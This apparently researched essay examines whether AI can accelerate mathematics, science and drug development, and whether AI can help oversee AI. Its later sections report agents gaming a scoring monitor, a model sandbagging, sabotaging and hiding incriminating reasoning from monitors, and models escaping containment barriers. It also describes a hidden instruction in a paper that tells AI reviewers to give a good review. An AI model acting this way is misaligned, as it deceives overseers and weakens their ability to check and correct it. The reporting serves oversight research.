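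The mismatch between the written paper and the Lean code probably doesn't invalidate the result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But Lean checked a different argument from the one in the paper, so mathematicians who want to reuse a step from the paper can't rely on that check.

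Lean also can't show that a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found published solutions that the person who maintains a list of these problems had missed.

Lean also doesn't help anyone understand the proof. OpenAI's release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that this proof passed Lean's check, but that humans appear to have understood almost none of the proofs in the release. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for years, wrote that the paper read like the work of someone on psychedelics.

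Human understanding is therefore scarce, but it may not limit how many theorems AI can prove. Four other papers in OpenAI's release already cite the zeta result, so AI can build on proofs before people have understood them. Human understanding matters more when people have to decide which results are important. The physicist Edward Witten calls the Yang-Mills proof a milestone but doubts it will change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory.

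### Research without a proof checker

In most research, nobody can state in advance exactly what would count as success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on two open-ended research questions. The questions came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for AI use, extra computing for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

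The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to those in the original papers, but discarded them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented these weak negative results as real findings. A third run, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

In this experiment, AI was better at finding faults than at correcting them. The agents failed despite repeatedly sending their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and noticed many of the faults that the human authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying a better approach, even though they had spent less than half of their AI budget.

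Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two questions are also too few to tell how often AI would succeed, and newer models may do better. The sample is small because each review needed an expert on the question and took days.

It can also be hard to establish what an AI contributed to a discovery. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. A laboratory test can show what an enzyme does, but to settle this dispute, someone would have to compare what the group told Claude with what Claude added. Until then, the discovery is poor evidence of how much AI speeds up biology.

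### Is peer review already overloaded?

Most fields rely on peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before publication. It is usually a much lighter check than replication. NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line.

Peer review was also unreliable before AI added to the load. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree about 25, each has accepted about 12 that the other rejected. A different committee would therefore have rejected about half of the accepted papers, as Kirgis and colleagues also report. They add that submissions have grown exponentially, so more papers go to reviewers who lack the right expertise.

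AI seems to be making invented references more common. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. In early 2026, about one paper in 277 cited a work that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. AI can also help catch these errors, since the auditors used it to separate invented references from badly formatted ones.

Hidden instructions can influence AI reviewers. One published paper contained an instruction for any AI reading it to give a good review, in tiny text that matched the colour of a graph. The publisher retracted the paper after an investigator found the text. Journals can screen for known tricks like this, but a check that authors can manipulate is much less reliable than Lean, where persuasive text has no effect.

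### Can thought replace experiments?

In his essay *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticised the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine could solve problems by thinking alone. He argued that an AI that had read everything published about cells still couldn't work out exactly how they age, because some of the necessary evidence doesn't exist yet. People would have to do experiments to get it, and those experiments could go no faster than living cells change.

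Kelly's argument is hard to answer where several explanations fit all the existing data. More thought can't show which one is right if they differ only about something nobody has observed. But AI could reduce the time spent on experiments by choosing them better, simulating some or running many at once.

Suppose a disease has 1,000 possible explanations, only one of which is right, and each experiment takes three months and gives a clear yes or no. The table shows how much difference better planning could make.

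| Method | Experiments | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Test the explanations one by one | About 500 on average | 125 years |
| Rule out half of the remaining explanations each time | 10 | 2.5 years |
| Plan those ten experiments in advance and run them together | 10 | 3 months |

The researchers can run all ten experiments at once because none depends on another's result. They number the explanations in binary, and each experiment tests one digit of the right explanation's number. Under any plan, getting the answer still takes at least as long as one experiment.

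Real experiments rarely divide the possibilities so neatly. Their results are often ambiguous, and the right explanation may not be among those considered. Better planning helps most when researchers already have good candidate explanations and quick ways to test them. There don't seem to be good data on how many laboratory experiments AI saves across a field. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents chose their experiments badly.

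Simulation works where scientists know the laws or have many similar cases to learn from. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins well enough to save laboratory work. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about five decades. A simulation of ageing would need comparable data on how ageing bodies change, and Kelly pointed out that people would still have to test it against real bodies in real time.

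Parallel testing works well in chemistry and materials science, where a robot can prepare many samples and the experiments are short. It helps less when each result determines the next experiment or when a study has to follow people for years.

Automated laboratories can also produce results faster than they can reliably check them. In 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their A-Lab in California had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. A team led by Josh Leeman re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory hadn't discovered any new materials. They thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions of known materials. The automated analysis of what the robots had made was not reliable enough. For the chain argument, the number of correctly identified materials matters more than the number of samples.

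### What a validated result costs

Let *c* be the cost of producing a candidate result, *v* the cost of checking it and *q* the share of candidates that turn out to be right. The cost of each validated result is

(c + v)/q.

Suppose a candidate result costs $9,000 to produce and $1,000 to check, and half are right. Each validated result then costs $20,000. If AI makes candidates free to produce, that falls to $2,000. But researchers may then propose less promising candidates. If only one in 20 is right, each validated result costs $20,000 again and requires 20 checks instead of two.

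AI can also reduce the number of expensive checks by screening candidates first. If 10 of 1,000 candidate molecules work, a laboratory has to test about 100 for each success. Suppose an AI screen keeps nine of the ten good molecules and wrongly keeps 10% of the others. The laboratory then tests 108 molecules and finds nine that work, or one for every 12 tests. But researchers can learn how often the screen is wrong only by testing some of its choices. The screen may also be least accurate for molecules unlike any tested before, which could include the most valuable ones.

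Most journals don't pay their peer reviewers, so a shortage of reviewers doesn't raise pay and attract more. The company that announces a result gets the publicity, while others do much of the checking. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results, which would shift some of the cost of checking back to the company. Drug companies have a stronger incentive to pay for validation, because they usually can't sell a drug without it.

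### Do ideas stall after discovery?

Research may face another bottleneck after validation. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, argues in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that ideas often stall when firms try to use and spread them. If so, even a large supply of validated ideas might do little for growth.

The argument relies on work by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who studied more than four decades of data on American firms. Bloom and colleagues had concluded that growth was slow despite rising research effort because ideas were getting harder to find. Fort and colleagues find that firms now get at least as many ideas from each dollar of research as before, and that those ideas still help firms grow about as much. Other trends, which affect all firms, have reduced growth.

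Fort and colleagues don't identify those trends. EIG suggests they include a slower spread of ideas from leading firms to others, slower workforce growth, and regulation that protects established companies. Patents, which are part of the data, are an imperfect measure of ideas because firms may patent smaller advances than they used to. If patented ideas had become much less valuable, their link with firms' growth should have weakened, but Fort and colleagues find that it has stayed fairly stable.

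If ideas spread slowly because firms lack the expertise to use them, AI could help a lot. One reader of the EIG article pointed out that an AI can pass on everything it has learned by copying its weights, the numbers that store this knowledge. A small manufacturer could then use the same AI engineer as the market leader. The manufacturer would still need money to replace its machines, and better engineering might not help if a rival or regulator kept it out of the market.

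## Would abundant intelligence end disease, or wait on clinical trials?

New treatments have to be tested on people, which takes years and depends on volunteers. Regulators require these trials because most drugs that look promising in a laboratory fail in patients.

### From an idea to an approved drug

Drug developers usually start with a target, such as a protein that helps cause a disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. They test the molecule on cells and animals, then on people in three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose, Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in more patients. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviews the results.

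*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) uses American data from 2000 to 2018 to estimate how long each stage takes. The table gives its averages, plus a figure for discovery from *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026). Each duration runs to the start of the next stage.

| Stage | Time (years) | Drugs that advance | Cost ($ million) | What takes the time |
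|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 3–4 | – | – | Thinking and laboratory work |
| Tests on cells and animals | 2.6 | 68% | 12 | Mostly waiting on cells and animals |
| Phase 1 | 1.4 | 60% | 7 | Recruiting volunteers and watching for harm |
| Phase 2 | 2.3 | 36% | 21 | Recruiting patients and waiting on their bodies |
| Phase 3 | 2.2 | 66% | 89 | The same, with more patients and hospitals |
| FDA review | 1.4 | 88% | 3 | Administration |

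About one in eight drugs that enter Phase 1 wins approval. Developing an approved drug costs $173 million on average, including studies after approval. Counting the drugs that failed raises this to $516 million, and also counting what investors could have earned elsewhere raises it to $879 million.

Trials have not become faster since then. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024. Recruiting patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9, and developers also lost time between trials.

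Waiting to see how a drug affects patients accounts for only part of the delay. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* estimates that testing one more drug in an existing trial for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, takes 37 months, although each patient's main follow-up lasts only six months. Recruitment and administration take up most of the remaining time. AI can help with both, for example by finding eligible patients and drafting documents, but patients still have to agree to take part.

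### What if discovery took no time?

By the table's figures, a successful drug takes about 13 years from target to approval. If AI made discovery instant, about 10 years would remain. If it also made the tests on cells and animals instant, about 7 years would remain, so the whole process would be less than twice as fast.

A higher success rate saves the time developers lose on failures, but it doesn't speed up a drug that would have succeeded anyway. The next table assumes that everything before Phase 1 takes no time. Its last column gives the average wait for a first approval if a developer tests candidates one at a time, starting the next when the previous one fails.

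| Trials | Time for a drug that succeeds (years) | Average wait, one candidate at a time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Today's speed and success rates | 7.2 | 27 |
| Phase 2 success rate doubles | 7.2 | 16 |
| Phase 2 success rate doubles, and trials and review take half as long | 3.6 | 8 |
| Every candidate succeeds, at today's speed | 7.2 | 7.2 |

A developer with enough money would test many candidates at once rather than wait 27 years. If 20 candidates entered trials together and their chances of approval were independent, there would be a 93% chance that at least one was approved after about seven years. The one-at-a-time figures are more accurate when researchers have to understand one failure before they can design a better drug.

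### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei forecasts that powerful AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He expects it to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths and cases by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

He argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times more frequent. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many came from small projects that nobody expected to succeed.

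He blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, because only a large study can detect a small benefit. A drug that works very well can be approved quickly, as the COVID mRNA vaccines were in nine months. He therefore expects a drug to need about a year from start to finish, and each disease to need "a few tries".

The forecast depends heavily on that one year. At today's speed, a Phase 2 failure comes about 3.7 years after a drug enters trials. If the second attempt succeeded, approval would come almost 11 years after the first trial began, just outside Amodei's window. If each attempt took a year, there would be time for several. The COVID vaccines are also a favourable example, because infections were so common in 2020 that researchers could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers within months.

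In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo replies that a better drug makes a trial more likely to succeed, but not faster. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Tests on rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs unusually well, and 83.7% of Phase 3 trials for these drugs succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. A Phase 3 trial costs $500 million to $1 billion and has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, until enough of them have broken bones.

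A rough calculation partly supports Amodei. Suppose 3% of untreated patients break a bone within three years. A three-year trial would need about 9,600 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a drug that prevents 30% of these fractures. If the drug prevented every fracture, the trial would need only about 500 patients, or about 1,600 if it lasted one year. So a much more effective drug could be tested in a smaller or shorter trial, although a one-year trial would not reveal harm that takes longer to appear. Drugs against ageing would be even harder to test.

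Running many trials in parallel would also require more volunteers. Based on Sertkaya and colleagues' averages, each approved drug requires about 6,300 trial participants, including those who tested drugs that failed. According to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025. Launching ten times as many each year would require about 5 million volunteers a year, or about 2 million if no drug ever failed. The world has enough people for that, but recruitment is already one of the slowest parts of a trial.

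### Better science, fewer drugs per dollar

A long decline in the productivity of drug research also challenges Amodei's forecast. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. Researchers call this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards because Moore's law describes chips becoming ever more powerful. Biology advanced enormously over the same period, so better knowledge and instruments have not been enough to make drugs cheaper to develop.

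Better predictions alone would not reverse the 80-fold decline. If no drug ever failed, the average cost of an approved drug would drop from $516 million to $173 million, only a threefold improvement. To recover the rest, developers would also have to spend much less on each successful drug, and trials make up most of that spending.

Predictions of how drugs will affect people could still improve a great deal. *Six decades of evidence* finds that between 80% and 91% of drugs entering trials have failed since the 1960s, and that about 77% of the reported failures had biological causes. One critic doubts that poor animal tests are the root cause of these failures, and the review states that there is no single cause. Whatever the cause, Teslo points out that AI learns about drugs mainly from cells and animals, and that it needs data from human trials to predict much better what happens in people.

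### How AI-designed drugs are doing

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Its developer, Takeda (2026), reports that about 70% of patients in two Phase 3 trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on a placebo and 30–32% on an older pill, apremilast. Serious adverse events occurred in 3% of patients on zasocitinib, 1.5% on apremilast and fewer than 1% on the placebo.

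BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes a third trial, in which more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu, a rival drug with the same target. The FDA accepted Takeda's application in September and expects to decide in the first quarter of 2027, more than a year after the first Phase 3 results.

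Zasocitinib is a useful test of Amodei's view that trials are large because drugs are weak. Its effect is so big that about a dozen patients per group would probably have been enough to show it beats a placebo. Yet the application draws on data from nearly 3,000 patients, some of whom Takeda followed for a year or more. Safety is a good reason to test that many. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

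How much credit AI deserves is disputed. Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with simulations based on physics.

AI deserves more credit for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, because AI found both the target and the molecule. Singh says going from the target to a candidate ready for further testing took 18 months, about half the usual time. In a Phase 2a trial at 21 sites in China, patients' lung capacity improved more at higher doses. The trial had only 71 patients, so larger trials still need to confirm the benefit.

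Other AI-designed drugs have done worse. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists several setbacks, including REC-994, which Recursion Pharmaceuticals found had limited efficacy. Exscientia stopped one programme after a competitor's results suggested that drugs of that kind would not work well.

*The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* cites an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1 but only 4 of 10 passed Phase 2. With so few drugs, the true success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97% in Phase 1 and from 12% to 74% in Phase 2.

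Newer figures are similar. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase 1, well above the rate at similar companies that did not use AI. It finds no advantage in Phase 2 and too few Phase 3 results to analyse. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a 45% Phase 2 success rate for AI companies, against 29% for the whole industry. The two sources may disagree about Phase 2 because Roland compares AI-enabled programmes only with those of similar companies.

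*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation for the gap between the phases. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, which AI seems to design well. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and AI does not yet seem much better at predicting that. If 75% of drugs passed Phase 1 and success rates in later phases stayed the same, about one in six drugs entering trials would win approval instead of one in eight. Raising the Phase 2 success rate to 45% as well would make it one in five.

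### Can anything replace a long trial?

A trial can use a **surrogate endpoint**, a measure that changes early, such as bone density, instead of waiting for the outcome patients care about, such as fractures. Teslo cites a study of cancer research that suggests how valuable this is. Regulators accept such measures for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers but only about half of those in solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment.

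A surrogate can also mislead. The heart drug pelacarsen lowers a cholesterol carrier in the blood that doctors associate with heart disease, but Novartis announced in September 2026 that the drug had not reduced major heart attacks or strokes. To trust a surrogate, researchers need trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, preferably for several kinds of drug. AI could analyse old trials for this if their owners shared the data. Teslo says getting regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate took 12 years, largely because the data were scattered among companies and nobody had much reason to pay for a measure that every competitor could use.

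Early measurements can help even when they cannot replace the final outcome. Pfizer's Phase 2 success rate rose from 19% to 53% when it began using biological markers to check its drugs, according to *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials*. Other changes at the company may have contributed.

Researchers can grow small pieces of human tissue and test drugs on them, which avoids the problem that animals and people can respond differently to a drug. To show that such a tissue model works, they could use it to predict the effects of drugs already tested in people, with the results hidden from whoever makes the predictions. Decades of old trials provide plenty of these drugs. However, success with familiar drugs would be weaker evidence that the model can predict the effects of a drug that works in a new way, and a piece of liver can't show what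 a drug does to the heart.

**Simulated patients.** The start-up BioinvestGPT simulates a trial by giving a model of the drug to virtual patients. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that in July 2026 the company shared predictions for several major trials before their results were known, and has been right about five of six. It wrongly predicted that pelacarsen would succeed. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since coin tosses would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time. Four of the six drugs disappointed, so predicting failure every time would have been right about four.

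A few hundred predictions, published before the trials, would be much better evidence. Each one needs a real trial to check it, so at first the simulator could only help companies choose which trials to run. If it proved reliable, companies could skip many trials that would have failed. They would then have fewer new results to check the simulator against, particularly for the drugs it rejected.

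**Adaptive designs.** An adaptive trial can change as results come in, for instance by dropping a dose that isn't working, and a platform trial tests several drugs under one organisation. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* assumes 37 months for a combined Phase 2 and 3, compared with a typical 6.7 years for separate ones. This is the easiest shortcut to trust, because statisticians can calculate in advance, without another trial, how often a design would lead to approval of a useless drug. The method reduces gaps and duplicated work in trials, but it doesn't make a disease progress faster, so in osteoporosis researchers would still have to wait years for fractures to occur.

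**Regulatory change.** In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the developer notifies the regulator. American trials must also go through the FDA. Teslo reports that Australian sites can start giving patients drugs in about half the time American sites take, though her evidence is informal interviews with industry leaders. Later in development, accelerated approval saves about three years, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, but the drugs that receive it might have moved quickly anyway.

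Countries' safety records could show, without new trials, whether lighter rules lead to more harm. AI could help collect and compare those records. Legislators and regulators would still have to decide how much risk to accept, so this shortcut depends on their consent more than the others do.

### Why a cure does not end a disease

Amodei notes that new medicines usually reach patients more successfully than other technologies reach their users, but says that poverty and inequality affect whether infectious disease can be eradicated everywhere. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis with drugs since the mid-twentieth century, for example, but the World Health Organization estimates that about 10.7 million people fell ill with it in 2024 and about 1.2 million died.

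Health services diagnosed only about 8.3 million of those who fell ill. Treatment succeeds in about 88% of cases when the usual drugs work against the bacteria. Applying that rate to everyone diagnosed, which is slightly generous, means treatment would cure about 68% of everyone who fell ill. A perfect drug that reached the same patients would raise this to 78%, while today's drugs would cure 88% if they reached everyone. Finding and treating the undiagnosed patients would therefore add about twice as many cures as perfecting the drug.

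Manufacturing is a smaller problem for tuberculosis, because the standard drugs are old and cheap. It would matter more for treatments such as CAR-T, a cancer therapy that companies usually make from each patient's own immune cells. Getting tuberculosis treatment to patients is harder. Software can already look for signs of the disease in chest X-rays, which helps where radiologists are scarce, but a clinic also needs an X-ray machine, a laboratory test to confirm the result and a reliable supply of drugs. Patients usually have to take the drugs for six months, although many feel better within weeks.

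Stopping treatment early can leave bacteria alive, and gaps in the supply of one drug can help resistant bacteria spread. Suppose one bacterium in a million can survive one drug, and one in 100 million can survive another. A patient carrying a billion bacteria has about 1,000 that survive the first drug and ten that survive the second, but almost certainly none that survives both. This is why doctors combine drugs. If a patient gets only one drug, the survivors can multiply and infect other people, for whom that drug no longer works.

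AI might design new antibiotics faster than bacteria become resistant to the old ones, but each new drug would still need clinical trials, and bacteria would start adapting to it as soon as doctors used it. How long it kept working would depend partly on whether clinics could get every patient to finish the course.

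## Can AI supply the oversight that AI requires?

Oversight means checking what AI systems do, and deciding what they may do, on behalf of the people answerable for those systems. When AI does twice as much work, there is twice as much to check. Oversight also depends on trust in a way that other inputs don't. A buyer who distrusts a generator's maker can still measure the electricity it produces, but a checker's approval is useful only if there is reason to trust the checker.

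*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) warns that the volume of AI's work could overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces anything that experts can't understand. It quotes a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. Now, he says, staff have to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, to read what the first copy wrote.

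### Who checks the checker?

If one AI checks another, someone has to check the checker. A third AI could do it, but it would need checking too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this regress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. People check the first model themselves. That model helps produce the evidence that its successor isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own, and the successor does the same for the next model. People hope that each new model is a small enough advance for the previous one to check.

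Errors can build up along such a chain. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, and nobody catches a mistake later, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 90%.

Adding checkers at each step helps only if they make different mistakes. In the table, a single checker misses 14.5% of faults. The last column assumes that 5% of faults are invisible to every checker, and that each checker independently misses a tenth of the rest.

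| Number of checkers | Faults missed if all errors are independent | Faults missed with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | Almost none | 5.0% |

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI checkers to share blind spots, because they often have the same weights or similar training data. Training an AI to win human approval also tends to remove the mistakes that people notice and leave the ones they don't. The most important judgements may be the hardest to check. An example is whether a model that behaves well in a test will also behave well when it could do serious harm. Later work corrects bad judgements in most sciences, but in alignment a company might deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovered the error.

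Human researchers share blind spots too, so AI checkers don't have to be perfect to be an improvement. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues because it argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work on methods for evaluating AI, including ways to detect a model that hides its goals. This would help most where people can confirm that a new method works before they rely on it.

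### Where the checking can stop

The regress ends once people have a good enough reason to accept a check without asking another AI about it. The best reason is a reliable test that is easy to run. For example, anyone can check a formal proof with a small program, without trusting the AI that wrote the proof. But nobody knows how to write a similar test for whether a research plan is wise or a model is honest.

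Where no such test exists, a company can use checkers that are as independent as possible, such as a competitor's model or an older model that people have studied longer. This probably reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the errors that both the checker and the model it checks would miss, because AI companies train their models on much of the same text.

People can also audit a random sample of AI's work. If 2% of an AI's code changes are faulty, an auditor who examines 149 changes chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty one. That sample size barely changes whether the AI made ten thousand changes or ten million, so human auditing can keep up as output grows. Sampling works much less well for rare disasters. To have the same chance of finding a fault that affects one change in a million, the auditor would have to examine about three million changes. Sampling also depends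 on the auditor being able to recognise a fault when they see it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing whether staff understand their work, as well as the work itself. Independent auditors would pick an experiment or a change to a system, and the staff responsible would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could, and a team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. The staff wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably yet. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for overseeing advanced AI that requires this kind of understanding before work can continue.

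Institutions can end the regress by holding someone accountable for faulty checks. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. They also cite a proposal for governments to license private firms to verify that AI companies obey the rules. The risk of losing its licence would give a firm a reason to check carefully, though it wouldn't guarantee that the checks are accurate.

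### How one company coped with too few reviewers

The software company that He and colleagues studied faced this problem on a small scale when its active developers began submitting 2.09 times as many code changes each. The number of changes merged into the main program more than doubled, whereas it would hardly have grown if review had been a strict bottleneck, like the single oven in the bakery. The share of submitted changes that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that they later reversed stayed flat.

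Careful human review behaved like a bottleneck. The share of changes that received a human review with a written comment fell by almost half while the total number of changes roughly tripled, so the number of carefully reviewed changes rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review. The number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold, and near the end of the study the company began to approve some changes automatically.

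The flat rate of reversals could mean that AI reviewers were as good as human ones, that human review had never prevented many reversals, or that the faults hadn't been found yet. To tell these apart, the company would have to assign changes at random to human or AI review and follow them for a long time.

AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable changes written by people, so human review still slowed the work that went through it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI has raised coding activity far more than software releases, and this delay may be one reason.

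### Can AI correct other AI?

The best evidence that AI can do oversight work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). For each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small AI model. The behaviours included deception, flattery (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and revealing private information. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip and received a score from a separate program, and repeated this for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

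For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never been told about. Methods the agents found on small models also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while the human ideas closed 20%. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

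This doesn't establish that the agents were better researchers. The people had to submit their ideas without testing them, whereas the agents could learn from each failure. The top AI method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated its score. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard this as a direct comparison. The experiment is much better evidence that AI can cheaply search through many possible fixes once people have decided how to measure success.

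The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the flagged methods became a final result. But the AI that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed the kinds of cheating that model tends to miss, and the true rate could be higher.

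In a smaller experiment, an AI improved a model slightly more capable than itself, as the chain of assessments would require. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. It raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released. However, the audit covered only the ten behaviours Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

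Nobody can use this method on a failure that has no test. Chen and colleagues also worry that some failures will appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, which would make every attempt at a fix slow and expensive. Alignment might then keep improving but fall further behind capability, because capability is easier to measure.

### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

AI companies often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. A model that is about to break a rule may write its plan there, and a second AI can search for such plans in far more text than people could read.

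OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that monitoring was harder with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test undetected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without monitors catching it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text.

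OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often. But fewer flags can mean less misbehaviour or weaker monitoring. If two models each misbehave 100 times, and a monitor catches 80% of the first model's cases but only 40% of the second's, the second model gets half as many flags. Other OpenAI tests also suggest that Astra is better behaved, and most of the evidence that it can evade monitors comes from tests in which people told it to try. Still, the simulation is less convincing because monitoring became harder at the same time.

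The next models may be even harder to monitor. Astra uses looped transformers, a design that runs data through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

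Here progress in AI made an existing form of oversight less reliable. OpenAI says it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. AI might help invent them, but people would have to check whether they work on models that have become good at avoiding detection.

### When missing safeguards stopped the work

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work because they didn't think their safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its models got past the barriers meant to contain them.

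| When (2026) | What the company held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Resumed |
| August | Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training, for several weeks | Stricter rules for tests |
| 20 September | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
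| Late September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Scrapped, and GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
| Reported in November | Anthropic: one stage of a recent model's training | Delayed to strengthen security |

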